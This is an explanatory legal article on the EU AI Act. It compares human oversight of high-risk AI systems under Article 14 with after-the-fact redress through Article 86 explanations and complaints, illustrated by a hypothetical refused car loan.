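# Human oversight before an AI decision and redress after it under the EU AI Act

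## Two safeguards and the failures they are meant to catch

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and most of its duties concern the systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these produce a score, ranking or recommendation that an organisation uses to decide whether to hire someone, lend to them, pay them a benefit or admit them to the country. Some of those decisions will be wrong, and the Act contains two safeguards against them. Human oversight, under Article 14, means that people supervise the system while it runs and can disregard its output or stop it. Redress comes after the decision, when the person who has lost out seeks a correction or compensation. The Act supports redress with a right to an explanation (Article 86) and a right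 to complain to a national authority (Article 85).

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank, an employer or a benefits agency. The affected person, a term Article 3 does not define, is the individual the deployer makes a decision about with the system's help. A bank that buys scoring software is the deployer and the software company is the provider, but a bank is both if it builds the software itself and uses it under its own name.

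A system is high-risk in either of two cases, which the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out as a checklist. Either it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or its provider specifies a purpose that matches a use in Annex III. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* covers eight areas, including hiring, public benefits, policing and migration. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud. Article 6(3) excludes some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task.

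An AI system can count as high-risk even if it only supports a decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a score, based on payment behaviour and income, that supports a decision on consumer credit. The same page puts a system for handling complaints about loan decisions outside point 5(b), as long as it does not score the person again. A bank could therefore have to meet the full set of high-risk duties for the AI that helps it refuse a loan, but none of them for the AI that handles complaints about the refusal.

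### Who checks, when, and with what power

| | Human oversight (Article 14) | Explanation (Article 86) | Complaint (Article 85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The deployer, through staff it assigns | The affected person | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act |
| When | While the system is in use, so possibly before a decision takes effect | After the decision | In practice, usually after a decision |
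| With what information | The output, the provider's instructions, the file, and potentially a view across many cases | The person's knowledge of their own life, plus the deployer's reasons | Whatever the complainant can show and the authority can find out |
| Power over the result | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | None; the person receives reasons | Enforcement of the Act, without a new decision for the complainant |

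The European Commission's *Article 14* text gives the overseer wide powers, with the stated aim of preventing or minimising risk. The Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Neither article obliges anyone to examine every case. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of the legal incentives around oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override, whether or not one is present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, also says that an overseer can intervene without taking part in each decision, and adds that a person who takes part in every decision but rubber-stamps the outputs provides no meaningful oversight. Human oversight is thus broader than pre-decision review, in which a person examines an output before the decision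 takes effect. A bank might argue that one analyst who watches trends and can halt the system is enough, in which case it's possible that nobody would read an individual applicant's file.

*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025), which gives developers working guidance on the Act, concludes that the Act provides no redress mechanisms for individuals and guarantees them no compensation. The European Commission's *Article 86* text entitles the affected person to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but a bank that wrongly refuses an applicant complies if it explains the refusal clearly. Complaints go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The Commission's AI Office enforces it for general-purpose models and certain systems.

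The European Commission's *Recital 170* page records the drafters' view that Union and national law already provide effective remedies. The right to complain under the Act adds to these, so how much an affected person can change depends on the field. One general remedy comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the rule: where the law allows such a decision, the person may demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Credit has a further remedy, which is important in the case that follows.

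### One refused loan, in order of time

Suppose an applicant asks her bank for 8,000 euros to buy a used car, which she needs for a job that starts in five weeks. The bank's scoring system rates her just below the cut-off, an employee looks at the score, and the bank refuses the loan. She asks why, complains, and eventually sues. The example is set in 2028 because the deployer's duties for Annex III systems apply only from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

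Oversight could affect her case before she applies. Someone at the bank who studies past refusals might notice that the system underrates a group of applicants. If the bank then has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use of the system. (A bank that follows the internal-governance rules of financial services law is treated as meeting the duty to monitor.) A correction at this stage would help her and everyone like her without her knowing about it.

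Between the score and the refusal, the employee has more power over the outcome than anyone will have later. The employee can check the file, call the applicant and set the score aside, which delays the applicant by perhaps a day. However, the Council of the EU's text of the Consumer Credit Directive allows a creditor to lend only where the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. The employee therefore needs a better assessment of the applicant's finances to override a low score, and can't do so out of sympathy alone.

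Once the bank has refused the loan, it is up to her to contest the decision. The directive requires the bank to inform her of the refusal without delay. If the bank relied on automated processing, it must also tell her so, and inform her of her right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. Article 18(8) then entitles her to an explanation of the assessment, a chance to express her views, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so it may add little in her case. Only the review can still get her the loan, and the same bank carries it out. She is entitled to the review whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee looked at the score, although the employee's involvement might remove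 her rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. If the review takes three weeks and succeeds, she can buy the car in time.

The directive requires member states to pass national laws, and not all have done so on time. Its rules cover credit of up to 100,000 euros and have applied since 20 November 2026, but Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported two days later that sector surveys still listed Spain and Portugal as late. Applicants there may have had less protection than the directive requires.

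If the bank's review fails, she can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority may investigate the scoring system, and its findings may spare later applicants the same problem, but it does not decide loan applications. A court can rule on her own case, but that may take a year or more, and the court depends on the records the bank has kept. The AI Act requires the system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. A bank stores them with the records that financial services law requires, and the directive separately obliges it to document the information behind its assessment. She may therefore be able to prove that the refusal was wrong, but the employer will have filled the job long before then.

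### Five reasons the refusal could be wrong

Nothing so far depends on why the refusal was a mistake, and the value of each safeguard turns on exactly that.

Suppose her file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. This is an individual error, meaning a mistake in one person's case. The entry looks like any other debt to the employee, who has no reason to check it again, but she would recognise it as false within seconds. The directive helps her to see it, since a creditor that refuses credit on the basis of a database search must tell her, free of charge, the result, which database it used and which categories of data it took into account. The employee can catch an error before the decision, but she is more likely to recognise this one, so redress may well work better than oversight here if the bank reviews the decision quickly.

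Suppose instead that the model treats months of parental leave as unemployment. This is a systematic error, meaning a fault in the rule, data or model that recurs across many cases. The applicant's explanation will list a gap in employment among the main elements, which sounds reasonable, and she has no other files to compare with her own. An employee who sees one score at a time is hardly better placed to notice the error. Someone who reviews refusals in bulk, as part of oversight in the broad sense, could find the pattern. If the applicant does spot the fault and wins her review, the bank changes one decision and may leave the model as it was. A complaint to the authority can affect more cases than a lawsuit over her loan.

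The system may also have worked as intended. In that case, the low score was sound, given her short employment history, but the employee wrongly followed it without weighing the new permanent contract in her file. Article 14 calls the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output "automation bias". Both safeguards can miss it, because it occurs within the human check and the colleague who handles the review may rely on the same score. It is also hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of Article 14, argues that for many oversight decisions it will be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to identify the correct, unbiased outcome to measure the reviewer against. In lending, for example, an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to show that she would have repaid it.

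A fourth possibility is that she never learns an AI system played a part, because the letter says only that the bank cannot offer her credit. She therefore does not ask for an explanation, and whatever was wrong with the score is not corrected. Article 26(11) of the Act is meant to prevent this by obliging deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that they are subject to the system's use. Recital 93, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says the deployer should also mention the right to an explanation, though a recital guides interpretation and creates no duty by itself. If the bank ignores the duty to inform her, she will not know that she has anything to complain about, whereas oversight does not depend on her knowing.

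A similar problem arises when the system overrates a borrower. The bank may lend her money she cannot repay, and people seldom contest an approval. The directive treats this as a harm, since one purpose of the creditworthiness assessment is to prevent over-indebtedness. An overseer can catch a wrong approval as easily as a wrong refusal. But Article 86 applies only where the person considers that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and by the time a borrower thinks so, she is usually in arrears.

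The last failure is harm that nobody can undo, here the lost job. Unlike the other four, it is the consequence of a mistake and can follow from any of them. A false debt entry is a nuisance if the bank corrects it in week three, but by week six she has already lost the job. Money may compensate her for some of the loss, if another law entitles her to it, but only a correction before the job's starting date prevents it.

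### Substitute, second layer, or a different job

The argument for replacing pre-decision review with redress depends on errors like the loan refused because of a namesake's debt. The applicant sees the mistake at once and has every reason to pursue it, and the bank can still grant the loan. If most wrong decisions were like this, a deployer could stop checking each case and spend the money saved on fast, well-informed reviews for people who object.

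*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, takes the more common view that oversight, complaints and explanations form one chain, "closing the loop from oversight to redress". On this view, redress catches errors that the human reviewer missed. This works only if the affected person can see the error and act before the damage is permanent. The false debt meets the first condition, but the parental-leave rule mostly does not, and neither does a refusal when the person never learns that AI was involved.

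Human oversight before a decision and redress after it may catch different failures. An affected person knows her own circumstances and an overseer can know the system's pattern of results, and neither kind of knowledge readily replaces the other. On this view, a generous right of appeal would leave systematic and hidden errors largely uncorrected, and a diligent overseer would still miss a plausible falsehood in a single file. The text of the Act cannot settle whether this view is correct. That depends on how often reviewers in real organisations correct the system's outputs, and on how many affected people contest a decision early enough for a correction to help them.

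## What Article 14 requires of the people who oversee a system

Article 14, titled "Human oversight", sets rules for how a provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. It places no direct duty on those people. Articles 13 and 26 connect the system's design to the deployer and its staff. What the bank's employee had to do before refusing the loan therefore depends on all three articles read together, and lawyers disagree about the answer.

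### The five paragraphs

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 14 does not define "effectively", and much of the legal argument is about what that word means. The legal scholar Melanie Fink analyses the requirement in terms of the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment, in a commentary chapter described in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026).

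Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when the system is used for its intended purpose or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so oversight serves partly as a backstop to measures such as testing and good data.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a company that supplies scoring software to a bank could make the program hold back every refusal until an employee enters a reason, or it could tell the bank in the manual to organise that step itself.

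Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

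A system can give an employee all five of these abilities even if the employee never uses them. The provider also has to enable them only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), takes this to mean that the intensity of oversight may vary, with periodic checks for a low-risk system and constant monitoring for a very autonomous one. He warns providers against using the phrase as a reason to drop oversight measures altogether.

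Only paragraph 5 expressly requires a human check before a decision. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception may therefore remove the check in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

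### How the duty passes from provider to deployer

Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider's instructions to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to use the system in accordance with those instructions. Under Article 26(2), overseers must be competent, trained and authorised, and have the necessary support. VDE, a German engineering association, also counts suspending use under Article 26(5) when risks or malfunctions arise as one of the deployer's oversight tasks.

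This division leaves most design choices to the provider, which knows least about daily use. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, point out that the provider must identify oversight measures without fully knowing the setting. A software company doesn't know, for instance, how many loan files each bank employee must clear in an hour, although that could determine whether the employee checks anything. They also point out that the Act does not oblige the provider and deployer to cooperate on these measures before first use, although Article 72, on monitoring after a product's launch, lets the provider learn from deployers later. The Act does not expressly require that overseers have enough time, which Corrêa and colleagues consider a serious omission.

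The Act seems to require deployers to oversee the system, but this central duty has to be inferred. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds only one explicit obligation relating to oversight, that competent people carry it out. Wojdyło explains that Article 26(2), read literally, specifies who should oversee a system if anyone does, and that a provider might leave oversight measures out of the instructions. He nonetheless concludes that deployers have a duty to oversee. The recitals treat oversight as necessary to reduce risk, and Article 27 obliges some deployers to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights, which would make little sense if they could choose to have none. His conclusion seems right, since a rule about overseers' qualifications would be largely pointless if a bank could decline to appoint any.

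### Whether someone must look at every case

The wording gives some support to both sides. Paragraph 4 refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation", which suggests attention to individual cases. However, paragraph 5 requires a check before each decision for only one type of system, which suggests that the drafters did not intend to require it for the others.

The narrow reading in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, that a power to override is enough, gains some support from *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which separates two roles. A person whose approval is necessary for any decision to issue is a gate. An overseer is a switch, because the process runs without them but they can change its course. Oversight in this sense can happen at three times:

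- An overseer who watches live can stop the decision in hand.
- One who audits the logs each week can only improve later decisions.
- One who sets limits in advance shapes which decisions the system can make at all, much as an engineer can adjust the thresholds for a car's emergency brake although no driver could intervene while it brakes.

The third kind matters most for AI agents, which may act too fast for anyone to follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that providers of high-risk agents would have to design for it if reacting to the agent's behaviour is not effective enough on its own. For the loan applicant, only the live overseer could have prevented the refusal.

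Wojdyło argues that when a person must review a result depends on whether it can be reversed. He imagines a system that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so he thinks a person must review each removal before it happens, with enough time to decide. Otherwise nobody could use the power in paragraph 4 to set the system aside in a particular situation. Where the deployer can reverse a result, he would allow review afterwards, even if it covers only the results that people challenge. He recommends regular testing of other results as good practice.

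On this reading, if a bank may limit its oversight to challenged refusals, the applicant's complaint triggers the oversight, and an applicant who doesn't complain may get none. It is also hard to say which decisions are reversible. The bank can withdraw the refusal, for instance, but cannot restore the lost job. If practical losses count, as the exam example suggests, many decisions on credit, hiring and benefits would need a prior check, but few would if only the formal decision counts. Wojdyło presents his conclusions as one possible interpretation, and the text does not settle which of these two versions of it is correct.

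A stricter rule would not necessarily protect people better. Fink observes that people are not good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, and that civil servants can be formally responsible for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. She argues for defining the goal of oversight first and giving humans tasks they can do well, such as listening to the person affected. If she is right, people required to review every file could end up signing off on many decisions while correcting few.

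The text probably contains no general duty to review decisions case by case. The best argument for such a duty in particular fields is that the results there can be irreversible, though no court ruling yet supports this argument.

### The standard and the guidelines

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge. The draft, from May 2026, is not binding and covers which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans further guidelines on the requirements for those systems and on the duties of providers and deployers, and any answer on case-by-case review would belong there. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a bank can't avoid the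 rules by having an employee sign each refusal.

More detail will come from a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the law once it is listed in the EU's Official Journal. The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appears in the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents lists three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also lists separate clauses on reaction times, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The inclusion of retrospective review suggests that, for some systems, a provider will be able to meet the standard without a check before the decision.

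DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and opened it to public enquiry until 7 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a faster procedure in which the two European bodies can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. The first edition may therefore contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out. The draft is mainly intended for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, so it may do less about staffing and workload at a bank that only buys its software. Meanwhile, national supervisors have issued their own advice. Spain's AESIA, for example, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) and will revise it as the standards develop.

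### Automation bias, and why the Act stops at awareness

Researchers documented automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, in aviation long before modern AI. It matters in law because a person can formally make a decision while the machine determines which way it goes. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and Article 14 appears to be the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias.

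A warning about automation bias may not be enough, given the causes the paper surveys. Psychologists treat the bias mainly as a problem of attention, and its likely causes include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, screen design, and whether the reviewer has to answer for the outcome. The deployer controls most of these, while the provider controls the screen and the instructions. Yet the duty concerning bias is in Article 14, which applies to providers, and the deployer's duties in Article 26 don't mention it.

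The legislative history does little to explain why the legislature required only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. The phrase was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021. The European Parliament had discussed experiments on over-reliance and called for safety by design and training to overcome it, but the final recitals contain nothing as explicit. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* suggests that the wording may be weak because researchers are still uncertain about what causes the bias in high-risk uses and what reduces it. People also sometimes make the opposite mistake and distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. A rule that punished every case of over-reliance might lead overseers to reject good outputs and so harm the people those outputs concern.

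That is a fair reason not to prescribe one remedy, but a weaker reason to accept a warning on the login screen as compliance. The paper predicts that some providers will treat the duty as mere notification, but argues that paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, so the measures must make automation bias less likely. A bank could, for example, have employees form their own view of a file before they see the score, an option Corrêa and colleagues also raise. But this works only if the supplier's software can hide the score until then. Better explanations are not a safe substitute, because some research has found that they can increase trust in a malfunctioning system. The draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, which could make the awareness rule more demanding if it stays in the final version.

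Article 14, including its awareness rule, does not apply to a system on the Annex III list if the provider itself assesses under Article 6(3) that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. Employees can rely too heavily on such a system too.

### A softer duty on AI literacy

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI systems sensibly, and applies to all AI systems, high-risk or not. Until July 2026 it required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, providers and deployers do not have to guarantee a specific level for any individual. According to the recitals, the stricter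 rule did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

A bank that offered its loan staff a reasonable course would now seem to comply with Article 4 even if one of them learned nothing from it. But Article 26(2) still requires the people the bank assigns to oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, and recital 91 specifically mentions an adequate level of AI literacy. The amendment therefore leaves the formal standard for designated overseers unchanged. It matters more for colleagues who use the system's output without being designated overseers, and for the period before Article 26 starts to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027.

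### What the affected person can do with Article 14

Article 14 refers to the affected person only indirectly, as someone whose health, safety or rights may be at risk. It gives her no express right to demand that a human look at her case, to see a record of the oversight, or to be heard by the overseer. The bank may therefore offer the listening that Fink thinks humans do well, but the applicant can insist on it only where other law, such as the consumer credit rules or the GDPR, gives her that right.

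A breach can still lead to a substantial fine for the provider, but the fine does not get the applicant her loan. To win compensation she needs a separate legal basis, because the Act, as Corrêa and colleagues note, does not directly regulate liability. That basis might be the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must transpose by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* highlights the directive's duties to disclose evidence and its rebuttable presumptions that a product was defective and caused the damage, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it could help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system but would be of little use to someone who lost a job offer because she was refused a loan. She would have to rely on other national or EU law and present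 the breach of Article 14 as evidence that the provider or the bank acted wrongly.

She would then have to prove the breach. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that a single decision will rarely show automation bias, since psychologists normally need many data points to establish a bias, and that re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much. It is more practical to have an expert examine the working conditions, such as the information the overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If the bank's records show that the employee confirmed forty refusals in ten minutes, the applicant has a decent argument that nobody considered her new contract.

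*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the Act's recording duty and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible. For example, a log that contains only the score, the outcome and the employee's number does not show what else was on the screen.

Even with complete records, people may dispute what the overseer should have noticed. Suppose a provider of hiring software defines a selection as fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but the overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not require them to use the provider's threshold. A court could find it hard to conclude that they failed in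 their oversight by letting the result stand.

The applicant may do better to argue that there was no meaningful human decision. A bank can comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still have made a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the score was decisive in practice. That claim does not require her to prove what the employee was thinking, and it leads to rights she can exercise herself.

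## What Article 86 lets an affected person ask for

Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller et al., 2025), a study for Austria's consumer protection ministry, points out that this is the only right in the AI Act that an affected person can enforce directly against the deployer. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", and under recital 171 it should give people a basis for exercising their other rights. It therefore fails its purpose if it arrives too late to support a challenge or is too vague to suggest grounds for one.

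### From amendment 68c to Article 86

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no right to explanation. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to lead to fewer wrong decisions, and the rules on transparency and traceability to make redress possible for the rest. The Council's position of December 2022 also left the right out. The European Parliament added it on 14 June 2023, as Article 68c of its amendments.

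Wendehorst and Dorffner's legal opinion for the same Austrian ministry, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (2025), gives the most detailed account of how the right can be enforced. They trace the amendment, at least indirectly, to wording that Wendehorst had proposed in an earlier opinion. The aim was to cover decisions in which a person takes a real part but still relies on the system's output. Many lawyers thought at the time that Article 22 of the GDPR did not cover such decisions.

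The final negotiations narrowed Parliament's text considerably:

| | Amendment 68c (June 2023) | Article 86 (final text) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | All high-risk AI systems | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
| Harm, as the person sees it | Health, safety, fundamental rights, "socio-economic well-being" or other rights under the Act | Health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | Role of the system, main parameters, related input data | Role of the system, main elements of the decision |
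| Relation to the GDPR | Applies independently of the GDPR's information rights | Applies only to the extent that other EU law does not provide the right |

### The conditions, one by one

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those in point 2, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure such as power and water supply. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product under Annex I. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system of that kind would have to seek an explanation under other law.

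Article 86 applies only if the deployer took the decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 is stricter and describes a decision "based mainly upon" the output. Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan, giving the system's score about a third of the weight and bank statements and a phone call the rest. The applicant has a right to an explanation under the article's wording, but perhaps not under the recital's, because the refusal is only partly based on the score.

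Hospes and colleagues prefer the article's wording, because the Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret a provision but does not let them override it. They would include any significant influence on the content or outcome of the decision, even if a human takes the whole decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner reach a similar test, under which the system's use must be of a kind that can materially influence the outcome. They argue that the legislature cannot have meant to pass a rule that adds nothing to the GDPR. This is reasonable, but the legislature also chose the word "mainly", and deployers that want to refuse an explanation will cite it.

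The decision must also produce legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A decision has a legal effect if it creates, changes or ends a legal position, for example by withdrawing a benefit. Refusing a loan does not change the applicant's legal position, so it fits better as a similarly significant effect. Most commentators think the legal effects must be unfavourable. Hospes and colleagues agree, but advise deployers to explain favourable decisions too in case of doubt. That would help a borrower whose creditworthiness the system overrated, because she could ask why the bank approved her before she fell into arrears.

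Finally, the person must consider that the decision has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view counts, so the bank cannot deny her an explanation merely because it thinks that refusing her credit protected her from debt. It is less clear whether a purely financial loss is enough. The negotiators dropped "socio-economic well-being" from Parliament's text, which suggests that it is not. But Hospes and colleagues infer from recital 5 that economic damage can also infringe fundamental rights, and think that the type and extent of the loss probably decide this. An applicant who loses a job over the credit refusal, or who suspects that the bank penalised her for parental leave, has a good case, while one who paid a slightly higher interest rate has a weaker one.

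The conditions also leave open whom to ask when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A phone company may buy a score from a credit reference agency and refuse a contract because of it. The phone company makes the decision, but the agency uses the AI system and is therefore the deployer. According to the study, the customer can probably demand the explanation from the agency, but she must first make a request under her GDPR right of access to find out which agency it was.

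Article 86(2) allows exceptions and restrictions in EU law, or in national law that complies with it. The right may therefore be narrower in some fields or countries than the first paragraph suggests.

### Systems that Article 6(3) exempts

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 86 also covers Annex III systems that Article 6(3) exempts from the high-risk category, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment.

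Most commentators say that Article 86 does not cover decisions made with a system exempted from high-risk classification, because the article applies only to high-risk systems. The exemption also presupposes that the system does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, so a deployer could hardly have based a decision on its output, which Article 86 also requires.

The objection is that this makes the right easy to evade. People want to know what the system did so they can decide whether to challenge the decision, and a deployer could avoid telling them by claiming that its system was only preparatory. AlgoSoc likewise warns that operators may use the exemptions for systems that should be subject to the Act's safeguards.

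Wendehorst and Dorffner propose a compromise in which Article 86 does not apply if the system already falls outside the high-risk category at the provider's level. But a deployer of a high-risk system cannot refuse an explanation by arguing that it used the system only for a minor task. It must explain that task, unless that kind of use could not affect the decision in any relevant way. This stops deployers from inventing exemptions after a complaint. It does not help someone whose case went through a system that the provider misclassified, and she is unlikely to know enough about the system to dispute the classification.

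### What the deployer must explain

The role of the system is the easier of the two parts to explain. Hospes and colleagues read Article 86 as requiring the deployer to describe when in the process it used the system, for what purpose, how much of the decision the output determined, how much room a human had to depart from that output, and how that person used this room in the case at hand. This connects redress to human oversight in practice, because an applicant who gets an honest answer learns whether anyone exercised the powers that Article 14 requires the system to provide.

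The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. The study counts among them the factors that led to the result, the data behind those factors, their weight, and the effects of the decision on the person. Two of these are open to dispute:

- **Input data.** Parliament's text mentioned it and the final text does not, so a deployer could argue that it need not disclose the data. The study replies that people can hardly exercise their rights if they don't know which data the decision rested on. They cannot always get it under the GDPR either, because input data is not always personal data.
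- **Weights.** The legal scholar Philipp Hacker doubts that Article 86 generally requires deployers to say which features influenced the output most, though he accepts that they must do so where these features are among the main elements. The study would include them, since weights can reveal discrimination.

The deployer does not have to hand over its full source code. The study calls for a rough description of how the algorithm works and of its most important parameters. Trade secrets may limit the detail but, according to the study, do not justify refusing all information. More detail is not always better, since a loan applicant could not use a list of several hundred parameters. The study adopts a rule of thumb from the legal literature that the more serious the expected harm, the more the explanation must offer.

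Suppose the applicant who wanted 8,000 euros for a used car asks her bank why it refused, and the bank sends this answer:

> We assess every application with a modern, regularly tested system that considers many factors, including income, payment history and employment. A member of our staff made the final decision. Our method is a trade secret, so we cannot give you further details.

The bank's explanation may be entirely true, but it is insufficient because she could not base a challenge on it. It lists the factors the bank considers for everybody and leaves out those that counted against her. It mentions a member of staff but not whether that person could depart from the score or looked at anything else.

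A sufficient answer might read:

> Our scoring system gave your application 571 points, and we normally lend from 580. An employee saw the score and your file and had the authority to approve the loan anyway, but did not, and did not contact you. Two entries lowered your score most. A debt of 640 euros, which the credit register lists as unpaid, had the larger effect, followed by a period without employment from March to October 2027. Your income and the size of the loan made little difference. The system does not read attachments, so your new employment contract had no effect on the score. If an entry is wrong, or if you want a person to review the decision, you can write to our lending department.

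She can now see that the debt belongs to someone else, that the bank recorded her parental leave as unemployment, and that the system ignored her contract. She can raise each of these points in the review that consumer credit law offers her. The last paragraph goes beyond Article 86, though the study recommends naming a contact for human review.

### What the article does not give

Article 86 sets no deadline. Hospes and colleagues suggest borrowing the GDPR's, which is one month, with two more for complex requests. Even one month would be too long for the applicant, whose new job starts five weeks after she applies for the loan. If the bank answers on the last day, a three-week review will end after the job has begun. Hospes and colleagues also borrow the GDPR's rule that the answer should normally be free.

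Article 86 does not entitle an affected person to a human review, a correction of the data or a new decision. For these, they must rely on the GDPR, consumer credit law or general contract law.

A Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice whether the right extends further. The case, C-806/24, is between the phone company Yettel Bulgaria and a consumer, and the Official Journal's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad* (2025) records that the questions arrived in November 2024. Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision Making* (2025) reports that the Bulgarian court asked whether the consumer can demand the algorithm itself, whether she can request human review, and if so, whether a judge must carry it out. The wording of Article 86 offers little support for either demand, because it mentions explanations but not review,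 and an algorithm alone would not clearly explain a decision to most people.

The same court later sent a second request in a dispute between the same parties. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2026) declared the request manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information.

In another referral, C-245/25, as reproduced by EU Law Radar, the court asks whether a deployer satisfies the right to an explanation if an expert has verified the AI's result on the basis of professional skill and experience. If so, a check before the decision could replace the explanation after it. An expert's check may make the result more reliable, but the affected person still does not know why it went against her, and she may know something about her own life that the expert does not.

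### The dependence on notice

A deployer owes an explanation only to someone who asks, so in practice the right depends on the notice that Article 26(11) requires. The duty to give notice is wider than Article 86 because it applies even if the system only assisted with the decision and the decision has no significant effects. For law enforcement, a separate data protection directive governs the notice.

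Article 26(11) does not specify when deployers must give notice or require them to mention Article 86. Hospes and colleagues use recital 93 to read it broadly, and recommend that deployers mention the right when they first use the system on someone's case and again in the letter announcing the decision. A sentence in a privacy policy that the applicant accepted months earlier would be a poor substitute for the second notice.

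If the deployer stays silent, the applicant may suspect that a system scored her but have no evidence of it. Wendehorst and Dorffner call this a gap in protection and try to close it by interpretation. They argue that a deployer should have to give some account of how it reached its decision if there are objective signs that it used a high-risk system. One sign could be that such systems are common in the sector, which would help most loan applicants. The legal basis would depend on the context. Between a bank and its customer, it could be the duty of care that comes with a contract or negotiations for one. They add that courts should not demand too much of deployers, because it is hard to prove that one did not use a system.

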